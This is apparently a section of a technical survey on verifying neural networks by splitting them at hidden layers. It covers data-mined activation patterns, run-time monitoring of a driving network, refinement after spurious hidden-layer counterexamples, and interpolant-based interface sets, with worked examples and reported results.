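Candidate hidden-layer specifications can be learned from data, but a verifier still has to prove them. CoVeNN already uses samples to choose which bounds to tighten. The methods in this section rely more on data. They run the network on many inputs, record the hidden activations, and look for a condition on those activations that is associated with acceptable outputs. Most then use a verifier to check the condition. One method instead checks the condition on each new input while the system runs, and never verifies the prefix.

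### Mining patterns with a decision tree

Prophecy, the method that Gopinath and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns activation patterns. A pattern requires some neurons in a layer to be on and others to be off, and leaves the rest free. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on every input in a dataset. Record which neurons in the chosen layer are on and whether the output satisfies the property.
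2. Fit a decision tree that predicts from the neuron states whether the property holds. Each branch depends on whether one neuron is on or off, so each path through the tree is a pattern.
3. Keep the paths that predict an acceptable output, but discard any "impure" path, meaning one that some input with an unacceptable output also follows.
4. Rank the remaining patterns by support, the number of inputs in the dataset that follow them.
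5. Ask a verifier to prove that every input following the pattern satisfies the property.

For a classifier, a single tree that predicts the class can provide patterns for all the classes at once.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has four hidden neurons:

- first hidden layer: a = ReLU(x1 − x2) and b = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- second hidden layer: c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(0.1b − 0.5a)
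- outputs: y1 = c − d and y2 = d − c
- property: y1 > y2, so the network predicts class 1

They mine the first hidden layer using five inputs:

| Input (x1, x2) | a | b | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |

The path "a on, b on" is impure because (1, 0) and (4, 3) both follow it. The tree in the paper gives the pattern "a on, b off", which has a support of two. This pattern is easy to prove. If b is 0 and a is positive, then c = 0.5a and d = 0, so y1 > y2. But the pattern misses some acceptable activations, because the network predicts class 1 whenever a > 0.4b, and on/off states can't express that inequality.

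A pattern can also be wrong even when all the inputs in the data that match it belong to the same class. A tree that branched on b first would stop at "b off", since both inputs in the data with b off belong to class 1. But the input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off, and the two outputs tie at 0.

When the verifier finds a counterexample like this, Prophecy strengthens the pattern by adding every neuron in the layer whose state is the same for all the supporting inputs. Here a is on for both, so the pattern becomes "a on, b off" and the proof succeeds. If the proof had failed again, Prophecy would have fixed every neuron in the layer to match one supporting input, and it would have discarded the pattern after a third failure. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding the counterexamples to the data and fitting a new tree, but this could take many verifier calls.

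Mining the patterns is fast. It took about 45 seconds per layer, using 384,221 inputs, on an aircraft collision-avoidance network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One pattern in the fifth layer had a support of 109,417 inputs, and Gopinath and colleagues used it to split proofs about the network into parts.

Some applications don't need a proof. In one experiment, a digit classifier stopped early and returned a class whenever its activations matched a pattern that had performed well on validation data. This cut running time by 22% but lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Even a few such errors would make an interface set invalid.

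### Why one pattern covers many input regions

A pattern defines a convex set at its own layer, because each on/off condition is a linear inequality on the weighted sum entering a neuron, and the points that satisfy several linear inequalities always form a convex set.

The inputs that follow the pattern may not form a convex set. In the widened running example, where x lies in [−2, 2], suppose the next layer contains the neuron r = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2). The pattern "r on" is a single inequality at that layer, h1 + h2 > 2. But h1 + h2 equals 2 for x in [−1, 1] and is larger outside it, so the inputs that turn r on form two separate intervals, [−2, −1) and (1, 2].

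In general, the network is linear wherever the states of all the earlier neurons are fixed, so each combination of those states contributes one convex region of inputs, which may be empty. For r, the states of h1 and h2 have four combinations. "Off, on" gives the left interval, "on, off" gives the right one, and the other two give empty regions. With k earlier neurons, there can be up to 2ᵏ regions. In the collision-avoidance network, the inputs supporting the fifth-layer pattern came from at least 3,600 such regions.

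A hidden layer is a good place for a specification because a short condition there can describe a very complicated set of inputs. On a digit classifier, Gopinath and colleagues found that layer patterns grouped images of the same digit written in different ways, while patterns that fixed all the earlier neurons grouped images that looked alike.

### Checking a pattern with or without the prefix

Gopinath and colleagues call a pattern valid if every network input that follows it leads to an acceptable output. The suffix triple requires more, because it covers every activation vector in the pattern, including any that no input can produce.

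In the four-neuron network, for example, the second-layer pattern "c on" is valid over inputs. If c is positive, then a > 0.4b, which forces d to be 0. A verifier that checks only the suffix doesn't have this constraint, so it can set c = 1 and d = 2, which gives y1 < y2. The suffix triple holds for "c on, d off" but not for "c on" alone.

Both kinds of check are sound, but a check over inputs still includes the prefix. A pattern from the literature may therefore need strengthening before it can be used in a separate proof about the suffix.

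### From on/off states to activation values

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the method into an automated tool and adds rules about activation values, such as "this neuron is at most 3.86". With these rules, a path through the tree describes a box, possibly unbounded in some directions, and several paths describe a union of boxes.

Such rules can express "h1 ≥ 1 or h2 ≥ 1", the interface set that backward analysis produced for the original running example, but the tree would never learn it. Every input in that example satisfies y ≥ 1, so the data contain no unacceptable outputs and the tree is a single leaf with no conditions. Mining works better for classifiers because inputs from the other classes provide the negative examples that this one lacks.

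To prove a rule, the tool draws one box around the training inputs that support the rule and another around their activations at the layer. It then uses Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to search for a misclassified input that lies in the first box and whose activations lie in the second. The proof therefore doesn't cover every input that satisfies the rule. For example, if a pixel is black in every supporting image, the proof covers only images where that pixel is black.

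If this proof fails, the tool fixes the layer's activations to those of one supporting input and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the input too. The last attempt always succeeds because it covers only one input, which the network is already known to classify as required. A successful result therefore means little unless one knows which attempt produced it.

The paper gives test results for three rules from a digit classifier, including one that predicts misclassification, and two rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Precision is the share of rule-satisfying images that have the predicted property, and recall is the share of images with that property that satisfy the rule.

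| Rule for | Test precision | Test recall | Formal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit 5 | 100% | 78.18% | proved within the boxes in 15 seconds |
| digit 2 | 94.66% | 18.44% | proved against six of the nine other digits |
| misclassified digit | 80% | 30% | none |
| CLIP correct | 66.99% | 69.00% | none |
| CLIP incorrect | 36.36% | 8.16% | none |

The only complete proof, for digit 5, is weak evidence for hidden-layer rules because its rule concerns the network's last layer, which has one neuron per digit. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and neuron 1 to be at most 1,237, so the network can't score 1 above 5. The thresholds rule out every other digit except 9 in the same way. The rule for digit 2 concerns a hidden layer. Marabou proved that the network wouldn't misclassify a 2 as any digit from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3, and the whole attempt took 20 minutes.

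For CLIP, Gopinath and colleagues mined rules from 263,168 activations per image in one layer of the image encoder, using 400 correctly classified and 97 misclassified pictures of cars and trucks. Extracting the rules took 81 seconds, so the mining step can handle a model of this size. The rules did poorly on test images, though the researchers consider them promising. The rule for correct classification accepted 69% of both the correctly classified and the misclassified test images, which corresponds to 69 of 100 and 34 of 49, so it didn't distinguish the two groups. With so many activations and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the training data by chance.

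### One pattern for a whole class

A tree often gives several patterns for the same class. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) instead looked for a single pattern that most inputs in a class share, using neurons from every layer. For each neuron, they computed the fraction of the class's training images that turn it on. The neuron must be on if this fraction is at least δ, must be off if it is at most 1 − δ, and can be either on or off otherwise.

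Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer images follow it. For the digit 1, on a network with four layers of 256 neurons, the test results were:

| δ | Images of 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, only 84% of the images of 1 follow the pattern, because each neuron can exclude a different 1% of them.

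For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network classifies every input following this pattern as a 1, however far the input is from any training image. The pattern for 1 covers 959 test images, while standard robustness proofs around the training images cover none, even for perturbations of 0.05, the largest in the 2021 verification competition. Geng and colleagues found that any two images of the same digit differ in at least one pixel by considerably more than that.

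Patterns for different digits should also not overlap, since an input can't belong to two classes. With δ = 1, Geng and colleagues could construct, for any two patterns, an input that followed both. They proved that no such input exists for any pair when δ = 0.99. The proof is immediate when one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off, and they used Marabou for the remaining pairs.

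They also added patterns to ordinary robustness queries. They took seven digit images with known adversarial examples and considered only perturbed images that follow the pattern for δ = 0.99. Marabou proved all seven queries for perturbations of 0.05 and six of the seven for 0.3. The adversarial examples still exist, but the new property excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. On a small convolutional network for colour photographs, a pattern with δ = 0.9 allowed Marabou to prove three of seven queries for perturbations of 0.12. Each of these queries covered only one wrong label.

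These patterns include neurons from every layer, so they are not interface sets for a single cut. One could keep only the part of a pattern at the cut, but the suffix verifier would then lose the information about the other layers' neurons, at least until it fixed the suffix's own neurons again. The prefix triple also requires every allowed input to follow the pattern, so covering 84% of the test images is not enough. A pattern is more likely to contain every output of the prefix when the input set is small, such as a small region around one picture.

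### Removing unnecessary neurons

A pattern with fewer conditions contains more activations, which makes the prefix triple easier to prove. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, look for minimal patterns, in which freeing any further neuron would make verification fail. They give three methods:

- Coarsen frees one neuron at a time, asks the verifier whether the property still holds, and restores the neuron if it doesn't.
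- StochCoarsen frees a random group of neurons at once. If the proof succeeds, it searches only among the neurons that remain.
- OptAdvPrune generates adversarial examples and keeps the neurons whose states in these examples differ from the pattern. It calls the verifier only at the end.

For the digit 0, on the same four-layer network as in the 2022 experiments, the results were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
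|---|---|---|---|
| original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

StochCoarsen needs less than 5% of the verifier calls that Coarsen makes and still covers most of the additional images. Each call can take up to five minutes, and if it times out, Geng and colleagues keep the neuron in the pattern, so a faster verifier might free more neurons. A minimal pattern isn't necessarily the smallest one, because freeing neurons in a different order can produce a different pattern.

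On a small cancer classifier, Coarsen reduced the patterns for the two classes from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and raised test coverage from about 81% to about 95%. VGG-19, the image classifier from the star-set experiments, was too large to verify, so Geng and colleagues mined patterns from the 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers and tested them with adversarial images. The patterns rejected all the adversarial images, but this is only empirical evidence, and each pattern covered on average only about 40% of its class's training images.

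Geng and colleagues check minimal patterns on the whole network, so a minimal pattern may be too weak for a separate proof of the suffix. In the four-neuron example, Coarsen would shorten "c on, d off" to "c on", which is enough when the verifier accounts for how c and d depend on the input. The shorter pattern covers no additional inputs, but it makes the suffix triple false. To find a minimal interface set for a separate suffix proof, Coarsen would have to call the verifier on the suffix alone.

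### Objections to learning from data

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* criticises the 2019 version of Prophecy for using a decision-tree algorithm that it describes as computationally demanding and exponential in the number of neurons. It also objects that Prophecy records only ReLU states at one layer that the user picks by hand, can't refine its specifications iteratively, and depends on training data. It notes that the published results cover only small networks and that Prophecy doesn't support residual networks, which have skip connections and were used to test CoVeNN.

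The objection about computing time is not convincing for mining, since extracting the CLIP rules from 263,168 activations took 81 seconds. Proving the rules is the slow part. Some of the other objections don't apply to the 2025 tool, which accepts conditions on activation values as well as on/off states, and can mine all the dense layers and try to prove the rule with the highest support. But it doesn't choose a layer based on how well it would divide a proof.

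Prophecy does have a simple form of refinement, but it can make the prefix triple false. Prophecy strengthens a pattern until the output property holds, which can exclude activations that allowed inputs produce. It has no systematic way to repair the triple when this happens. CoVeNN instead tightens a box that always contains the image, so its prefix triple stays true.

Prophecy's dependence on data limits what it can find but doesn't affect soundness, as with CoVeNN's samples. The objection about size is harder to answer, because the 2025 paper reports no complete proof of a hidden-layer rule, even for its simple digit classifier.

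However, a proved pattern is easier to reuse than CoVeNN's boxes. If a pattern guarantees that the network predicts a certain class, the same proof can serve every property that requires that class, and the verifier only has to prove the prefix triple again for each new input set. CoVeNN computes its boxes from one input set, so a different input set generally requires new boxes.

### Leaving the prefix unverified

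For some networks, the prefix triple can't be stated. Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied one such network in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. Developed by Audi, it takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a set of inequalities on pixels. Allowing every possible image doesn't help, because the verifier finds textureless counterexamples that look nothing like a road.

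Their method, from 2020, works at a layer close to the output:

1. Train a small classifier that takes the activations at this layer and predicts whether the road bends to the right.
2. Run the network on the training images and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron at the layer. These ranges form a box.
3. Use mixed-integer programming to prove that no point in the box makes the classifier answer "yes" and the suffix suggest steering far left.
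4. While the car is driving, check whether the activations for each image lie in the box, and raise a warning if they don't.

The box is an interface set, but the run-time check replaces the prefix triple. The guarantee is that if an image's activations lie in the box and the classifier outputs "yes", the network doesn't suggest steering far left. The proof covers every point in the box, so the guarantee holds even for images unlike any in the training data, and it doesn't depend on what the prefix has learned.

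But the proof covers only images for which the classifier answers "yes", so it doesn't apply if the road bends right and the classifier answers "no". Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability of this error over all images. They conclude that the original claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network's outputs on the classifier's training images are also safe. This figure can be misleading when right bends are rare. If 5% of images show a right bend and γ is 1%, the classifier misses one right bend in five. One also has to estimate γ from data, and the estimate may not hold for a different road.

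The classifier fails for some conditions. When Cheng and colleagues tried to use it to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They suggest that the late layers had discarded this information because it wasn't needed to compute the network's output.

### What a warning means

A warning means only that the proof doesn't cover the current image, and the output may still be correct. In the running example, where the box is [0, 2] × [0, 2], an input of 1.5 produces (2.5, 0) and triggers a warning, although the output of 2.5 satisfies y ≥ 1. Cheng and colleagues interpret a warning as a possible sign that the training data has gaps or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. They don't specify how the car should respond, so its designers would have to provide a fallback.

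Warnings can also occur under ordinary conditions. Suppose the box is built from m independent images and a new image comes from the same source. For a given neuron, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 values, so the chance that it falls outside the recorded range is at most 2/(m + 1). For n neurons, the chance of a warning is at most 2n/(m + 1), which is about 2% for 100 neurons and 10,000 images. But successive video frames are not independent, and Cheng and colleagues took their images from one segment of a German motorway. The rate on other roads could be much higher.

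An image that triggers no warning may still differ from the training data, for two reasons. First, a box includes combinations of values that never occurred together, as well as values in any gaps between the recorded ones. If the running example's data contained only inputs from −1 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, the box would still be [0, 2] × [0, 2], and the input 0 would pass the check. Second, the prefix can map very different images to similar activations, since a neuron that is off outputs zero however negative its input was. The suffix proof still applies to any image that passes, but the small classifier may give the wrong answer for an image unlike those it was trained on.

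Cheng and colleagues found that boxes were often too loose for the suffix proof. In some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each pair of neighbouring neurons, which takes little computation to find and monitor. These extra bounds help only if they constrain the right relation between neurons. In the running example, h2 − h1 ranges from −2 to 2, so bounding the difference doesn't exclude (0, 0), where the suffix fails, but bounding the sum would.

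With these methods, they proved some properties of the Audi network, such as the one about steering far left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right. They suspect that the network itself is responsible, but the recorded ranges may instead be too loose for a proof.

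## What if a counterexample appears only at the hidden layer?

When a suffix proof fails, the verifier may return a point in the interface set where the suffix gives an unacceptable output. That point alone doesn't show whether the network is wrong or the set is too loose, and Cheng and colleagues were unsure which was true for the Audi network. In the running example, with the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] and the property y ≥ 1, the suffix fails at (0, 0), but no allowed input produces that point, so it is a spurious hidden-layer counterexample.

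A tool can check whether the prefix can produce a hidden-layer counterexample. If it can't, the tool tightens the interface set and tries the suffix proof again. This loop is a form of counterexample-guided refinement, a standard technique in software verification.

### Can any input produce the point?

A verifier that relaxes ReLUs may return a point where only the relaxed suffix fails, so the tool should first run the real suffix on that point, which takes a single pass. Suppose the suffix is y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) and the property is y ≥ 0. A lower bounding line with slope 0.5 gives −0.5 at (0, 0), but the real output is 0, which satisfies the property. In that case, the suffix needs a more precise analysis, and the interface set can stay as it is.

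If the suffix really fails at the point h\*, the next step is a reachability check, which asks whether some allowed input x satisfies N₁(x) = h\*. It has three possible outcomes:

- The verifier finds such an input. The whole network gives an unacceptable output for it, so the property is false.
- The verifier proves that no such input exists. The point is spurious, and the property may be true or false.
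- The verifier runs out of time. The tool can't safely remove the point from the interface set, since an allowed input might produce it.

For a prefix with a single ReLU layer, the check is a linear program. A positive activation c means the neuron's weighted sum equals c, and a zero activation means the sum is at most 0. For (0, 0), the conditions are x + 1 ≤ 0 and 1 − x ≤ 0, which require x ≤ −1 and x ≥ 1, so no input produces (0, 0).

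An exact check of one point can miss a real violation nearby. In the widened example, where x is in [−2, 2] and the box at the cut is [0, 3] × [0, 3], the property y ≤ 2.5 is false. If the verifier returns (3, 0), the check finds x = 2 and refutes the property. If it returns (2.8, 0.1), the check correctly reports that no input produces this point, because h1 = 2.8 requires x = 1.8, where h2 is 0. But x = 1.8 also violates the property, because the network outputs 2.8 there. The image is a bent line in a two-dimensional box, and a point the verifier picks from the box will rarely lie exactly on it. A tool should therefore also search for inputs whose activations are close to h\* and run the whole network on each one.

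### Why the check can be as hard as the original query

When the prefix has more than one layer, the activations before its last layer are unknown, and the check can become very hard. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (2019) shows this with a reduction from 3-SAT, whose formulas consist of three-part clauses. In the simplest version, each input is −1 for false or 1 for true. Each clause has a ReLU neuron that outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some input sets every clause neuron to 0.

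The construction also works for inputs anywhere in [−1, 1] if a second layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each input x. This sum is the absolute value of x, so requiring it to be 1 forces x to be −1 or 1. Checking whether a two-layer prefix can produce one particular point is then as hard as solving the formula.

Finding an approximate input is also hard. *MixCon* (2020) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximately recover the input of a two-layer ReLU network from its hidden representation, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (2023) notes that a close enough point is often sufficient for people who invert image generators, who face the same problem. In verification, a close point can lead to a real counterexample but can't prove that a hidden point is unreachable.

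A tool can also check whether the prefix can reach a region around h\*, which gives more information than checking one point but no longer provides the exact equations that made the single-layer check easy. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether some valid input leads to a valid output is NP-hard even for networks with just one layer and simple conditions on the input and output. The problem is in NP because a linear program can check the rest once the on/off state of every ReLU has been guessed. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version, extends the hardness result to networks that use only ReLU activations.

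If the region contains every activation at which the suffix fails, the reachability check is equivalent to the original query. In practice, the aim is to choose a region that is small enough to rule out quickly but whose proof also excludes many other bad activations.

### Removing more than one point

Excluding only (0, 0) barely helps, because the verifier can return (0.001, 0) next. The suffix fails throughout the triangle h1 + h2 < 1, which has an area of 0.5 inside the box. Even if each round removed a square with sides of 0.01, covering the triangle would take about 5,000 rounds, and the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of neurons at the cut.

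Intersecting the box with the half-space h1 + h2 ≥ 1 removes the whole triangle at once, and the suffix proof succeeds on the resulting interface set. The tool must also prove that the prefix satisfies this inequality, which follows here from (x + 1) + (1 − x) = 2. The weaker inequality h1 + h2 ≥ 0.5 also holds for the prefix and excludes (0, 0), but it leaves a strip where the suffix still fails. The inequality h1 ≥ 0.1 excludes (0, 0) too, but it is unsound because the input x = −1 produces (0, 2).

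*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) applies a similar idea to whole networks. It takes the constraints DeepPoly computes and adds the condition that the output violates the property. The resulting constraints are linear, so a linear program can test whether they have a common solution. If they don't, the whole region is spurious and the property holds. Otherwise, the method uses the constraints to refine the region.

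At a cut, the linear program would contain the relaxed prefix and the condition that the suffix fails. For the widened example, it would include h1 ≥ x + 1, h2 ≥ 1 − x and h1 + h2 < 1. The first two imply h1 + h2 ≥ 2, so the program has no solution. If the suffix contains ReLUs, the activations that make it fail may not form a convex set. The tool can then start with the suffix's activation pattern at the counterexample. The suffix is linear for that pattern, so one linear program can test all the failing activations that share it.

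### Splitting the input or removing the cut

Splitting the input lets the tool keep using boxes. In the original example, splitting at 0 bounds the suffix's output within [1, 3] on each half, which proves y ≥ 1.

A stronger property needs more splits. For an input interval of width w, the lower bounds on h1 and h2 add up to 2 − w. Proving y ≥ 1.9 therefore takes 20 intervals of width 0.1, whereas the half-space h1 + h2 ≥ 2 proves it without splitting. Splitting is more useful when the tool can't find a good half-space, or when the image bends so much that no single convex set can prove the property.

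The counterexample can indicate where to split the input range. Here h1 = 0 only at x = −1 and h2 = 0 only at x = 1, so the point (0, 0) combines activations from opposite ends of the range. Any split between those ends excludes it. Larger problems need an automatic rule, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples to guide branching inside a monolithic verifier. The paper considers finding them with exact linear programming but notes that the solvers usually run on CPUs. A failed adversarial attack provides neither a counterexample nor a proof.

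Its chosen method directly minimises the linear lower bound that the verifier has already computed. Over a box, the minimum is at the lower end of the range for each variable with a positive coefficient and at the upper end for each variable with a negative one. For the suffix of the running example, where the bound is h1 + h2, this gives (0, 0) without a solver.

If neither half-spaces nor splits are enough, the tool can move the cut or merge the two pieces next to it. In a chain of K pieces, merging two neighbours leaves the other K − 2 proofs valid, because their interface sets don't change. The merged piece keeps all the dependence that the cut lost, but its proof needs more memory and covers more unstable neurons, so merging is best as a last resort. In the running example, merging would restore the monolithic problem.

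CoVeNN does not use counterexamples. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes, as future work, using violations to identify which dimensions of an interface set need tightening. This should help when a narrow interval has a large effect on the suffix, but not in the running example, where the box is already as tight as possible.

### How a small proof can give a general half-space

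A proof that one small hidden region is unreachable can also provide the half-space, through a Craig interpolant. Suppose two statements A and B can't both be true. An interpolant is a statement that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only the variables they share. If A describes the prefix and B describes a region at the cut, the shared variables are the hidden activations. Rümmer (2025), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, explains that verification tools use interpolants in the same way to find intermediate assertions, which are conditions that the first part of a program guarantees and the second part needs.

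For linear inequalities, the interpolant comes from Farkas' lemma. If a list of inequalities has no common solution, multiplying each by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results gives an impossible inequality, such as −2 ≥ 0. The part of this sum that comes from A is an interpolant.

Suppose the tool wants to show that the prefix can't reach the small square [0, 0.1] × [0, 0.1] around the counterexample. It needs four inequalities:

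- from the prefix: h1 − x − 1 ≥ 0 and h2 + x − 1 ≥ 0
- from the square: 0.1 − h1 ≥ 0 and 0.1 − h2 ≥ 0

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives −1.8 ≥ 0, which is impossible, so the square is unreachable. The prefix's part of the sum is h1 + h2 − 2 ≥ 0. The input x cancels because the total is a constant and the inequalities for the square don't contain x. Proving that a square of area 0.01 is unreachable therefore gives the half-space h1 + h2 ≥ 2, which excludes every activation at which the suffix fails.

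This result depends on the multipliers. The prefix also satisfies x + 1 ≥ 0, since x is at least −1. If we multiply the two prefix inequalities above by 10 and 1, multiply this third one by 9, and add the results, we get 10h1 + h2 ≥ 2. This is also a valid interpolant for the same square, but it still allows (0.2, 0), where the suffix outputs 0.2. The tool would need another round, or it could choose the multipliers by optimisation.

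The square's side of the proof also yields an interpolant. The square's inequalities add up to 0.2 − h1 − h2 ≥ 0, and negating this gives h1 + h2 > 0.2. The prefix satisfies this constraint, but the constraint excludes only a small corner of the box, so the interpolant from the prefix's side is much more useful for this kind of refinement.

Unstable ReLUs complicate the result because the proof must consider both of their states. According to Rümmer, if the two cases come from A, the final interpolant is "I or J", where I and J are the interpolants for each case, and if the cases come from B, it is "I and J". An unstable neuron in the prefix can thus make the interface set non-convex, and many such neurons can make its description very long. In the widened example, the three reachable cases all allow the same half-space, h1 + h2 ≥ 2, so the interpolant needs no "or".

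When a network is cut at several layers, a solver can compute a sequence interpolant from a single proof, with one statement per cut. Each statement, together with the next piece of the network, implies the next statement, so the sequence gives all the interface sets for the chain of triples. These interpolants also tend to contain only the variables that the proof needed, which helps in a wide layer where most neurons may not matter for the property.

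However, interpolation saves work only if the proof that produces the interpolant is easier than the original proof. If B contains every failing activation, or if a solver has already refuted the whole chain at once, the property is proved before anyone computes an interpolant. The interpolants may still help prove other properties.

### Interpolants in binarized networks

*Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes a complete verifier that searches across a cut in this way. In a binarized network, almost all weights, and all activations passed between blocks of layers, are −1 or 1. Each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. Because the sum is a whole number, the threshold can be rounded up without changing the output, and the condition becomes a minimum number of inputs that must match their weights.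 For example, a neuron with the condition x1 − x2 ≥ −1 outputs 1 unless x1 = −1 and x2 = 1. The network can therefore be written exactly as a Boolean formula and given to a satisfiability (SAT) solver.

The method divides this formula in two. The generator describes the allowed perturbations of an image and the first block of the network. The verifier, in this paper's sense, describes the remaining blocks and the condition that the predicted label is wrong. The two formulas share only the activations at the cut. The search repeats these steps:

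1. Find a perturbation that satisfies the generator, and record the activations it produces.
2. Ask whether the verifier formula can be true with these activations. If it can, the perturbation is a real adversarial example, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, extract an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the activations that is already enough to guarantee the correct label. This core serves as the interpolant.
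4. Add a condition to the generator that excludes every activation vector containing this core.

If the generator has no solutions left, the network is robust on that image. The search always ends because there are finitely many activation vectors and each round excludes at least one. A small core excludes far more. For instance, if 12 of 200 activations are enough to guarantee the label, one round excludes all 2¹⁸⁸ vectors that share those 12 values.

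This search never encounters a spurious hidden-layer counterexample, because it starts from activations that real inputs produce. It generalises why a reachable activation is safe, whereas the loop in the running example generalises why an unsafe activation is unreachable. Both can end with a valid interface set. In this search, that set is the union of all the cores, because each core guarantees the correct label and together they cover every activation vector the generator can produce.

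Narodytska and colleagues tested the method on ordinary handwritten digits, rotated digits and digits with photographic backgrounds. Their networks had four internal blocks, with 200 neurons in the first and 100 in each of the others, followed by an output block. The networks correctly classified 95.7% of the ordinary digits, 71% of the rotated digits and 70% of the digits with photographic backgrounds. For each dataset, the researchers used 200 correctly classified images, 20 per digit, and allowed each pixel's whole-number value to change by at most 1, 3 or 5. The search first changed only the half of the pixels with the most influence on the output, then all of them if it found no adversarial example. The time limit was 300 seconds.

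The comparison included the guided search, a SAT solver on the undivided formula, and an integer-programming solver. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The table shows how many of the 200 images each method solved, either by finding an adversarial example or by proving robustness. The average time per solved image is in brackets.

| Dataset | Maximum change | Guided search | Undivided SAT | Integer programming |
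|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 171 (34.1 s) | 180 (77.3 s) | 130 (31.5 s) |
| Ordinary | 3 | 181 (35.1 s) | 187 (77.6 s) | 148 (29.0 s) |
| Ordinary | 5 | 188 (36.3 s) | 191 (79.5 s) | 165 (29.1 s) |
| Rotated | 1 | 197 (13.5 s) | 179 (57.4 s) | 125 (10.9 s) |
| Rotated | 3 | 198 (13.7 s) | 193 (61.5 s) | 155 (9.3 s) |
| Rotated | 5 | 198 (13.7 s) | 196 (62.7 s) | 170 (11.3 s) |
| Backgrounds | 1 | 191 (12.8 s) | 191 (18.3 s) | 143 (40.8 s) |
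| Backgrounds | 3 | 119 (44.6 s) | 107 (43.8 s) | 67 (52.7 s) |
| Backgrounds | 5 | 116 (47.4 s) | 104 (48.8 s) | 70 (53.8 s) |

Of the 1,800 problems, the guided search solved 1,559 and the undivided SAT search solved 1,528, so cutting the formula helped only slightly overall. The guided search solved fewer of the ordinary digits at every perturbation size, but it was usually much faster on the problems it did solve. The average times are hard to compare directly because each method solved a different set of images.

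The benefit for proofs seems smaller still. The paper reports the number of images proved robust only for the dataset with backgrounds. For a maximum change of 1, both SAT methods proved 138 images robust. For a change of 3, the guided search found 11 more adversarial examples than the undivided search, but only one more robustness proof (21 against 20). The pattern was the same for a change of 5, with 4 proofs against 3.

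### Interpolants in real-valued networks

An unsatisfiable core is much less useful when activations are real numbers. If "h3 = 0.27 and h7 = 1.1" guarantees the correct output, the tool can exclude only activations with exactly those two values. To exclude a larger region, it needs inequalities, which Farkas' lemma can provide.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) computes such interpolants for ReLU networks to explain their classifications, but over the inputs rather than the hidden activations. The method starts with a sample that the network has classified. Statement A fixes every input feature to its value in the sample, and statement B describes the network together with the condition that it predicts a different class. The interpolant is a region of inputs that contains the sample and in which the network always predicts the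 original class. Computing it takes one solver call, whereas earlier methods relax the features one at a time.

The same method could work at a cut if one treats the suffix as the network and a hidden activation vector as the sample. In the running example, x = 0 produces the activation (1, 1). Adding h1 − 1 ≥ 0, h2 − 1 ≥ 0 and the failure condition 1 − h1 − h2 > 0 gives −1 > 0, a contradiction. The interpolant from the sample's side is h1 + h2 ≥ 2, and the one from the failure condition's side is h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Each contains the whole image, so one activation would be enough to find an interface set. In a larger network, the region around one activation will usually miss part of the image, and repeating the process is not guaranteed to finish unless the set of activations is finite.

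Labbaf and colleagues tested several interpolation algorithms that produce regions of different sizes. Each took about 0.04 seconds per sample on a heart-attack classifier with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and about 10 seconds on a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The algorithm that produces the logically strongest statements left every feature fixed, so its region was just the original sample. The weakest statements for the digit classifier contained about 67,000 inequalities and equations on average, compared with 209 for the algorithms of intermediate strength. A formula that long would be hard to use as the input condition of another verifier.

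Running time also increased sharply as the number of hidden layers rose from one to four. Labbaf and colleagues suggest that their solver is slow on deep networks because it has no optimisations for neural networks, and they leave the study of hidden layers to future work.

A follow-up, *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026), reduced the problem with depth by using the on/off states of the hidden neurons at the sample. The method either has the solver try those states first or fixes some neurons to them. Fixing a neuron removes a case from the proof, and adding the condition that the neuron stays in that state keeps the explanation sound. One version fixes every neuron except those whose states differ between the sample and a nearby adversarial example.

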